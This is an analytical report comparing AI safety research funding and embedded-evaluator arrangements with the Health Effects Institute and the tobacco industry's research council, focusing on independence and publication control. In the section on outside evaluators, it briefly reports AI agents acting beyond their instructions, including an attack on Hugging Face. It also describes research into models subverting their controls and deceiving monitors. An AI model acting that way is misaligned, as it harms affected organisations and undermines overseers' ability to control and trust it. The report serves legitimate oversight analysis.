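The complaint about the fund's size is fairer for the years after 2023. Ten million dollars was a reasonable start for a fund with no staff, no record and few obvious applicants. Three years later, the fund had a widely cited benchmark and far more applicants than it could support, and its founders' revenue had multiplied. If $2.8 million is left, the fund can pay for one more trial on the 2025 scale and two virology benchmarks, but if the balance is nearer $1 million, it cannot pay for the trial.

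## OpenAI's own grants, the UK Alignment Project and assessors inside the companies

In December 2023, about two months after the AI Safety Fund launched, OpenAI promised another $10 million to outside researchers. Its only partner was Eric Schmidt, who had also donated to the fund. The $10 million was nearly as much as the fund had raised from its eight donors.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

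The money was for research on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, the field in which OpenAI's Superalignment team worked. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in the field, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline, while the AI Safety Fund later took far longer.

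The topics followed the team's own research. One was "weak-to-strong generalization", or how a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superhuman AI. The team was studying this by having a weaker model guide a stronger one. OpenAI also asked for work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on using AI to help people check other AI systems. It welcomed proposals on honesty, tests, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

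This is a strong influence on the agenda, and OpenAI was open about it. The company wanted outsiders to help solve a problem its own staff were working on. These grantees were less likely to embarrass OpenAI than researchers paid to look for dangerous capabilities in its products, although a study of its models' honesty might well have embarrassed it.

The programme had no outside administrator. OpenAI received and answered the applications, so its staff evidently chose the grantees. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt. If that unconfirmed claim is right, OpenAI paid for half or less of a programme it controlled.

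The announcement did not offer access to unreleased models. The team promised that grantees' work would be shared publicly, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. It is unclear from this promise whether OpenAI would see papers first or could ask for changes.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. There seems to be no full public list of the grantees, and it is unclear how much of the $10 million OpenAI paid out or who managed the grants afterward. There is no sign of a second round.

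The AI Safety Fund went through something similar when Meridian closed, but it had several donors with a public stake in it and an industry body ready to take over. A reorganisation can end a programme that one team runs inside one company, and no outsider has standing to ask what happened to the unspent money.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, so the project's subject overlaps heavily with that of the Fast Grants. But here the institute runs the competition, and the companies only contribute to it.

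According to UK AISI, the UK Alignment Project had £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI gives its contribution as $7.5 million. At the exchange rate implied by those two figures, the project's total is about $36 million, more than three times the AI Safety Fund's original total.

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. The companies' combined share must be larger, but the public figures do not show by how much. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's sum but otherwise mentions only "support from Microsoft and others". The Alignment Project also lists Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, among its funders, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies. Amazon's contribution may be partly computing time, which the business sells. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft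 back UK Alignment Project*, a news aggregator's summary, adds Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. At least three of the AI Safety Fund's four founding companies therefore back the Alignment Project. Schmidt has backed both of these and the Fast Grants.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and announced the first 60 grantees in early 2026. About 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded, a lower rate than in the AI Safety Fund's second round. The average grant was around £450,000 and the maximum was £1 million. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research* gives the minimum as £50,000.

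The grantees work in eight countries. Besides money and computing power, they get mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. It is unclear whether anyone reviews their papers before publication.

Having a government body choose the projects removes the most direct conflict of interest. The Forum's staff answer to the companies, but UK AISI's staff answer to ministers and risk very little by turning down a proposal that OpenAI likes.

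OpenAI has said that its money would not affect the choice of projects and would only increase the number of approved teams that could be funded, Particle News reports. The timing makes this believable for the first round, although OpenAI may have been in talks for months before its funding was announced. UK AISI had already set the subject, taken applications and drawn up a shortlist when it welcomed OpenAI as a funder in the same announcement that named the grantees.

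Donors still have some influence. OpenAI can decline to give again, and a fund that loses a fifth of its budget has to shrink or find another donor. This gives the organisers a reason to keep the topics attractive to companies, even if no company asks them to. Donors also choose which public programmes to support. Alignment research is useful to developers, who need their models to follow instructions, but a public fund for research on whether AI companies keep their promises might have trouble attracting the same donors.

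UK AISI has other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. They let it test unreleased models, and that access matters far more to its main work than £5.6 million does. The government also wants people to use AI, and its press release describes alignment research as "building public trust in the technologies already reshaping public services". A ministry with that aim can choose research more independently than the companies could, but it may still be reluctant to see findings that make the technology look unfit for use.

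The project also has a personal link to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. According to Schmidt Sciences, Kolter sits on the advisory board that guides the project's strategy, along with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln. He was apparently an adviser before OpenAI became a donor, so there is no reason to think the donation bought a seat. But he would have a clear conflict of interest if the advisory board discussed a change of topics that OpenAI wanted. The project at least names its advisers, unlike the AI Safety Fund.

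A second round was due to open in summer 2026, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. It is unclear whether it opened on time. The new round will be a better test than the first because OpenAI and Microsoft will already be funders when applications come in.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Neither programme lets researchers see what goes on inside a company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outsiders do so, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted beyond their instructions. In one, OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar pledge and signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

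Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose staff are to red-team new models and test their alignment and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million in about 18 days.

Anthropic pays for this work directly. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but said no such source existed yet. This is a little odd, because Anthropic helped found the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie had proposed expanding for this purpose. However, the fund would have needed much more money to take on the job.

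Accenture was also already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its direct contract with Anthropic and heavy use of Claude Code make it a poor example of that rule.

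METR, the nonprofit that also took part in the novice trial, is a much better example of an assessor inside a company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

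METR has fairly strong rights to publish. Anthropic cannot veto its reports, but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was removed. These details come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

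METR had worked under weaker terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made small changes to wording and method in response to the company's comments, but changed no conclusions.

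Greater access led to heavier redaction. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

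In that post, METR describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information. Anthropic had announced narrower categories three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have run under separate terms.

The redactions have a reasonable justification, because if AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how would help every competitor, including careless ones. That account would also be commercially valuable, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety or profit mattered more in the decision to redact it. Readers have to take the conclusions largely on METR's word, but METR was able to publish conclusions that were unwelcome to the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

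### Who pays METR

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but the companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units of text they charge for). In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times the AI Safety Fund's original size. Losing the free tokens would therefore be a minor problem, but much of METR's work would end if it lost access to the models.

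For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. No grant was involved, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its process and how far it contested redactions. This is better evidence of pressure on an evaluator than most critics of industry money can offer, because it comes from the evaluator.

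### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI began in September 2026 by publishing four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly do the same for software companies, so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before there is a fix. This delay is easier to justify for a weakness in a safeguard than for a finding about how the company trains its models.

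On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts limit what readers can judge.

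The rule for conversations with OpenAI's staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and half-remembered facts. But an employee's account is often the only evidence that a test went badly or that a manager overruled someone, and in those cases the rule gives OpenAI close to a veto over publishing the finding.

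Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

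Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models. The public will therefore miss the part of the assessment that only an embedded team could supply, since outsiders can already test released models to some extent but have no other way to learn about internal ones. The board committee will get these results, and that access will have some value if its members are willing to act against the company's executives.

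METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the training run and access that the two sides had agreed on.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI recently wanted to buy is an awkward choice of assessor. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire or Apollo.

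The programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

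### What the access costs

Assessors inside the companies can study unreleased models and training records, whereas the AI Safety Fund's first grantees could study only deployed models. In exchange, the assessors accept limits on what they may examine, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

The better access also lets assessors examine the companies' conduct, which the fund's calls left out. METR is to report on Anthropic's safety practices and incidents as well as its models, and an outsider probably could not do this well without Anthropic's cooperation.

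The same few organisations appear in all these arrangements. Apollo and SecureBio, for example, are grantees of the AI Safety Fund. A grant from a pooled fund is only a minor tie to any one company, and the several joint studies Apollo had already done with OpenAI are probably a closer tie. But a small organisation that gets money from the companies' fund and access from one of the companies has two reasons to avoid a quarrel with them.

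In the table, "assessors" means the four organisations working with OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who holds or supplies the money | Who sets the topics | Who selects the researchers | What access they get | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund before June 2025 | Meridian Prime | Meridian Prime, with company experts among its advisers | Meridian Prime | Mainly released models | Unclear; the grant agreement is no longer on public view |
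| AI Safety Fund since June 2025 | The Forum manages it; the account holder is unclear | The Forum | The Forum | No special access announced | Unclear |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Apparently OpenAI, with part of the money from Schmidt | OpenAI | OpenAI | No special access announced | Unclear; OpenAI promised that the work would be public |
| Alignment Project | Renaissance Philanthropy administers grants from a public, company and philanthropic pool | UK AISI, with an advisory board | UK AISI | Computing and mentoring | Unclear |
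| Anthropic and METR | METR's own donors; Anthropic supplies access and tokens | METR, within its assessment of Anthropic's risks and practices | Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI and its assessors | METR and Transluce take no fee; unclear for Apollo and Goodfire | OpenAI and each assessor agree the scope | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors; OpenAI can seek redactions and delays, and Transluce cannot publish on internal models |

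## Two older industry funds: the Health Effects Institute and the tobacco research council

The AI programmes are too new for anyone to know how well their safeguards hold up under pressure. Public health has two pooled industry funds with much longer records. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980, and it has repeatedly published findings inconvenient for the vehicle makers. Cigarette companies funded the Council for Tobacco Research from 1954 until legal settlements required them to close it in 1998. A federal court later found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades, partly through the council.

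Both bodies mainly paid scientists at universities and other research institutions to run their own studies, and both asked outside experts to judge the proposals. Those two features are not enough to protect a fund from its donors' influence.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute grew out of a Clean Air Act requirement, introduced in 1977, that vehicle companies test how their emissions affected health. The EPA and the companies got on badly, and their research did little to advance understanding. *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the institute's slides on its history, calls this "dueling, defensive science". The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives agreed there had to be a better way, and the institute opened in 1980.

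The EPA traditionally pays half the cost of the Health Effects Institute's core research, and vehicle and engine makers pay the other half. The sponsors included 24 manufacturers in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, and 28 by 2000. The EPA has provided its half in multiyear awards, including $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

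The Health Effects Institute is funded by both a regulator and the firms it regulates. They tend to want different answers, so if one pressured the institute, the other would have a reason to object. None of the AI Safety Fund's donors is a regulator.

A board of directors governs the institute. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, was its first chairman, from 1980 to 2001. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 11 directors, most of them current or retired academics and none identified as an employee of a vehicle maker. HEI Energy's *Our mission*, which describes the institute's work on oil and gas, promises a board "not affiliated with sponsors". The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* does not explain who nominates directors or whether sponsors must approve them. Sponsors with a veto over appointments could have some influence without a seat.

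The Health Effects Institute divides its scientific work between two committees of scientists. The Research Committee helps to write a five-year plan, chooses projects and oversees them. The Review Committee evaluates the results and, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, has no role in selecting or overseeing studies. The committees are separate so that the reviewers don't have the stake in a study's success that people would have after choosing it and overseeing it for three years. The reviewers' commentary appears alongside the investigators' report, so readers get the findings and an outside critique together.

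The institute also commits to publishing the results of every project, which is a stronger protection than giving researchers the freedom to publish. A scientist who is free to publish may still leave a dull or awkward result unpublished, especially if she hopes for another grant from the same funder. If the institute publishes everything, she doesn't have to make that choice, and a sponsor gains nothing by hinting that it would rather a result stayed private.

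Two of the institute's publications, both paid for in part by vehicle makers, are decent evidence that the arrangement works. A 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes asthma worse in children. A 2025 study by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and his colleagues found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies.

### The dispute over two air pollution studies

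The institute's hardest test came in 1997, over two studies of fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, Douglas Dockery and colleagues had followed 8,111 adults in the northeastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. C. Arden Pope and colleagues then used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults in 154 cities. Among the 50 cities with measurements of fine particles, death rates were 17 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

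The EPA relied partly on these results when it set new national limits on fine particles in 1997. In *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, a paper hostile to the limits, Arnett (2010) writes that officials estimated partial compliance would cost $6.3 billion. He puts the true cost at $70 billion a year or more.

Some of the objections were scientific. Critics thought the researchers had not fully allowed for the possibility that people in polluted cities also smoked more or exercised less. The studies also used only one to nine years of pollution readings to explain deaths that might reflect a lifetime's exposure.

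The other complaint was that outsiders could not check the data. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the original records released. Harvard and the Cancer Society had promised participants confidentiality, so they instead asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it full access.

### Who did the reanalysis

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the board chose a panel of nine experts under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The board did not consider anyone who had worked on either study. People who had spoken publicly about the new limits could still serve, but the board looked at what they had said and in what tone.

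The panel then held an open competition, and 13 teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. Under its conflict-of-interest rules, a team was at a disadvantage if it had done research to support either side's position on the limits, worked closely with the original investigators, or helped write the EPA's own review of the science. The panel chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A second competition produced a separate team to audit the data.

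Industry had input early on through an advisory board that also included members from government, universities and campaign groups. The board commented on the plan of analysis and the first stages of the work. A special panel of the Review Committee, with some additional experts, then assessed the finished report, and the private sponsors did not review it. In the laboratory trial of AI help for novices, by contrast, the Frontier Model Forum had a representative on the board that authorised publication.

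The original investigators cooperated throughout but took no part in the new analysis. They were able to publish their comments in the same volume.

### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first checked the published numbers and found a few errors in coding and in which subjects the original researchers had included, none of which changed the results much. The team then repeated the original calculations. The table gives relative risks, where 1.26 means a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The last column converts the new figures to a common scale, assuming that each extra unit of pollution multiplies the death rate by the same factor.

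| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Reanalysis | Increase in deaths per 10 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 14% |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 7% |

So the original arithmetic was sound. But the last column shows that the two studies' estimates of the harm from a given amount of pollution differed by a factor of two.

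In the second stage, the team tried other statistical models and added data that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as physical activity and marital status. These changes made little difference to the results, but the link between pollution and death tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

Three changes weakened the link. Allowing for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, for example, substantially reduced the estimated effect, although it remained statistically significant.

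Another had to do with geography. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air, and similar death rates for reasons unconnected with air, so the 154 cities provide less independent evidence than 154 unrelated cities would. When the team corrected for this in the Cancer Society data, the estimated effect of fine particles shrank but did not disappear. The reviewers warned that the correction might go too far, because fine particles drift across whole regions and a method that removes regional differences may remove some of the real effect.

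The most awkward result for the EPA concerned sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil. It was also associated with deaths, and including it in the models weakened the association between fine particles and deaths. The team concluded that more than one pollutant in city air might be responsible. The reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

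Industry and the EPA had both helped to pay for the report, and neither got everything it might have wanted. The report upheld the studies that industry disputed, but it also made the case against fine particles less clear-cut. The novice trial's donors never faced a test like this. In its 2025 annual report, looking back after 25 years, the institute says only that the reanalysis confirmed the original findings, which is a fair summary but omits the sulphur dioxide result.

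### Criticism of the institute

The reanalysis did not end the argument. Ten years later Arnett still dismissed relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17 as weak associations. The Fox News opinion piece *The EPA's Secret Science* complained that the Cancer Society had used 70,000 volunteers, not trained collectors, to gather its data. This complaint has some merit, because a reanalysis can test whether researchers handled their records properly but can do little about wrong answers people gave the volunteers years before.

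Critics also kept calling the studies "secret science". Krewski's team had seen the confidential records but the public had not, so everyone else had to trust the institute. People who distrusted the EPA had little reason to trust an institute that got half its core money from it. Scott Pruitt repeated the charge when he ran the agency. By then, newer evidence had tended to support the institute's verdict. Researchers at Harvard had reexamined the question using Medicare records, a much larger and more public source. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that they found higher death rates even where pollution was below the legal limit. The institute's longer follow-up of the Cancer Society study had also suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than people had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms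 health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

The complaint about the EPA still has some merit, because a public co-funder is not automatically neutral, and in 1997 the EPA had just issued the rule that the two studies supported. The institute's design works because its sponsors' interests conflict. It would work less well in a dispute where the regulator and the industry wanted the same answer, which could easily happen in AI because governments often want the technology to succeed.

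Sponsors also have some influence on the agenda. The institute claims complete autonomy in setting its priorities, but it takes sponsors' advice when it writes its five-year plan. Separate review and full publication don't help if a question is left out of the plan.

The Health Effects Institute is also slow. Six years after the institute opened, GAO found 49 projects under way and only four completed. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to the published report. That was tolerable for a question about decades of exposure to polluted air, but a three-year check on an AI model would be finished long after the developer had replaced the model.

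### The institute's money today

The institute took in $13.3 million in the year to June 2025, more than the AI Safety Fund's original total. The EPA's core grant for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million the year before to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of these two sources combined therefore dropped from 45 to 30 per cent.

The EPA still provided most of the institute's revenue, about 56 per cent. That included $5.1 million under contracts for energy research, more than double the previous year's figure. But contract money for oil and gas studies cannot replace core money, which the institute can use across its main programme.

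The annual report does not explain why the core grant fell, though timing may be the reason. The EPA has also been breaking up its research office, as E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports. That office published the fact sheet celebrating the partnership. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets have fallen by 44 per cent in two years, to $5.9 million. The Health Effects Institute's *Announcements* (2026) still advertised jobs in November 2026. If the public half of the core money shrinks further, the arrangement will lose the balance it depends on, even if no one changes a rule.

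### The tobacco companies' council

Seven cigarette companies and seven related businesses founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in January 1954. By then, at least five published studies of patients and populations had examined the link between smoking and disease. The founders announced the committee with an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The committee gave its first grants that summer and became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

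*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* is one of the fullest accounts of how the tobacco research council worked. McAllister, a biochemist who spent 21 years at the council and became its scientific director, gave this written evidence for the tobacco companies in the US government's fraud case against them, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. His concessions are more useful than his praise because he had strong reason to describe the council favorably.

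On his account, a Scientific Advisory Board rated the applications for ordinary grants, and the scientific director then decided, on its advice, which ones to fund and for how much. The money went to scientists at medical schools, hospitals and research institutes, because the council had no laboratory. It promised them "complete scientific freedom", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry in an advocacy wiki. The council also published 40 annual reports with information about its grants and the resulting papers, and sent them to the libraries of all American medical schools. The Frontier Model Forum's current pages give less information about the AI Safety Fund's first round than those reports gave about the council's grants.

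Cigarette companies controlled the council above the level of its scientists. They appointed representatives to the board of directors, which set the annual budget, and then paid that budget. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. McAllister says the directors stayed out of the choice of grants, except that in 1978 they authorised the council's lawyers to make sure that research stayed within its legally permitted activities. For several years afterwards lawyers reviewed some applications, and McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies.

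The stated reason for that review was proper, since a nonprofit must obey the law, but the review also gave the companies' lawyers a role in selecting research. An information-hazard review could give AI companies a similar role if their staff conducted it.

### Projects the lawyers chose

From 1966 to 1990 the council also handled the money for Special Projects, which were separate from its ordinary grants. In its proposed findings, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended which projects to approve and that the companies accepted their recommendations. The department discussed these projects under the same heading as "witness development", which meant cultivating scientists who might testify for the industry in court.

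Those claims came from one party to a lawsuit, but the judge, Gladys Kessler, largely agreed with them. Her opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) put the Special Projects under the heading of joint research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers". She found a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged.

In 1994 and 1995, researchers obtained internal papers of Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, some of them from an anonymous source. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses confidential research reports and lawyers' memoranda to examine how lawyers helped select projects and how the industry used the results to influence public policy. A companion paper, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), introduces the wider collection. Litigation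 later forced the industry to release far more documents, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million, including the council's records.

The council had been giving grants for about forty years by the time those studies appeared. Anyone who had judged it by its annual reports would have seen qualified scientists, good universities and a long list of publications. The council benefited from having two channels, because the ordinary grants gave it a good reputation that the Special Projects could use. The Frontier Model Forum also makes some grants outside the AI Safety Fund. There is no sign that it uses them this way, but the tobacco case is a good reason to apply the same published rules to both kinds of grant.

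### How sound research helped the companies

Many of the council's ordinary grants paid for genuine science on worthwhile subjects, including how cancers begin, how arteries become diseased and how nicotine acts on the body. But this research did not necessarily give smokers the information they needed, and about 50 pages of McAllister's evidence deal with whether it was relevant to smoking and health at all. A study of how cells divide, for example, may help to cure cancer in forty years, but it won't help anyone decide whether to stop smoking now.

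Research of this kind helped the companies even when nobody interfered with it. While the studies continued, a spokesman could sound responsible while saying that the industry was looking into the matter and that the cause of cancer was still unknown. Even if a grantee's finding that heredity or a virus contributed to a disease was true, a company's lawyer could use it to offer a jury another explanation for a smoker's death.

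In a memorandum of May 1972, Fred Panzer, who worked on public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, told its president that the companies had followed a single strategy for nearly twenty years. Its elements included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and "encouraging objective scientific research", according to a passage from the court's opinion that SourceWatch reproduces. Panzer evidently saw no conflict between the two. The companies used the research mainly to keep the question open, and accurate research could do that.

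Cigarette companies and vehicle makers could each benefit from paying for honest research on the other's product. A sound study linking dirty air to lung disease helps a cigarette company in the same way as the asbestos research that tobacco companies promoted. Sound research on smoking likewise helps vehicle makers, and critics of the Six Cities Study argued that smoking might account for part of its result.

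SourceWatch is harsher, arguing that the council had no need to interfere because it picked scientists who were friendly to the industry and dependent on its grants. That is probably true of some of them, but it is too sweeping a claim about a programme that ran for more than four decades, and the case against the council holds without it.

In June 1997 the cigarette makers agreed to support federal legislation that would have required them to dissolve the council, and the council stopped making new grants. The legislation failed, but in May 1998 the companies agreed to close the council as part of a settlement with the state of Minnesota, which had sued them, and it formally dissolved on 6 November. The larger Master Settlement Agreement with other states, later that year, contained the same requirement. Researchers with existing grants got their remaining money early, and the last payments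 went out in March 1999.

### The features that separated them

| Feature | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Core money | Traditionally half from the EPA, half from vehicle and engine makers | Tobacco companies |
| Governing board | Directors with no affiliation to sponsors | Cigarette companies' representatives |
| Choice of projects | Committee of outside scientists | Scientific director and advisory board for ordinary grants; lawyers' recommendations for Special Projects |
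| Review of results | A second committee with no part in choosing the projects | No comparable committee known |
| Publication | The institute publishes all results, with a commentary | Grantees published papers, which the council listed |
| Length of funding | Multi-year public awards, recently smaller | A budget the companies approved each year |

Control of appointments probably mattered most. The council had outside scientists on its advisory board, but the companies ran the body above it, so they could bring lawyers into the process or fund research without going through the board. Since the AI Safety Fund's outside administrator closed, the fund has been closer to the council than to the institute on this point, because the member companies appoint the directors of the Forum that manages it.

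The institute also has a public co-funder, which the council lacked. A public co-funder could have asked the council each year why so little of the money went to the question smokers cared about, while the tobacco companies had no reason to ask. Among the newer AI programmes, the UK's Alignment Project most resembles the institute in this respect.

Separate review and a duty to publish protect results, so they would have helped the council less, because its main fault was its research agenda. Most of its ordinary research could have passed the institute's Review Committee. These safeguards would have made more difference to the Special Projects, where lawyers had an interest in which findings became public.

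The value of secure funding is harder to judge. A yearly budget gives donors a regular chance to show displeasure, and a five-year guarantee removes that chance for a while. But the tobacco council's funding was secure enough in practice, because the companies were satisfied with what they got and kept paying for decades.

These conclusions rest on two cases that differ in nearly every respect, so nobody can tell from them how much each feature contributed. The public co-funder may have made most of the difference and the committees little, or the other way round.

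### How far the comparison applies to AI

Kessler found that the cigarette companies had internally recognised the growing evidence against smoking before 1964, while denying it in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her conclusion that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents". There is no comparable finding against the AI Safety Fund's donors. AI companies publicise many of the dangers of their products, and the fund pays outsiders to look for several of them.

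That openness covers some risks better than others. The tobacco council is a poor guide to research on biological weapons, but it may be a better guide to subjects the fund's calls for proposals left out, such as users' dependence on chatbots.

Vehicle makers and cigarette companies also had different reasons to fear accurate research, and this may explain as much as the design of their funds does. If research shows that exhaust fumes kill people, a vehicle maker can build a cleaner engine and go on selling cars. It may even gain from rules that also bind its competitors. A cigarette company had no such easy remedy, because using the product as intended caused the harm. AI developers are usually in the vehicle makers' position. When a test shows that a model gives dangerous help, they can add a safeguard and still release the model, so they have some reason to want the test to be accurate.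 They would be closer to the cigarette companies' position if a study found a danger that no safeguard could fix.

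## What studies show about company money and the choice of research questions

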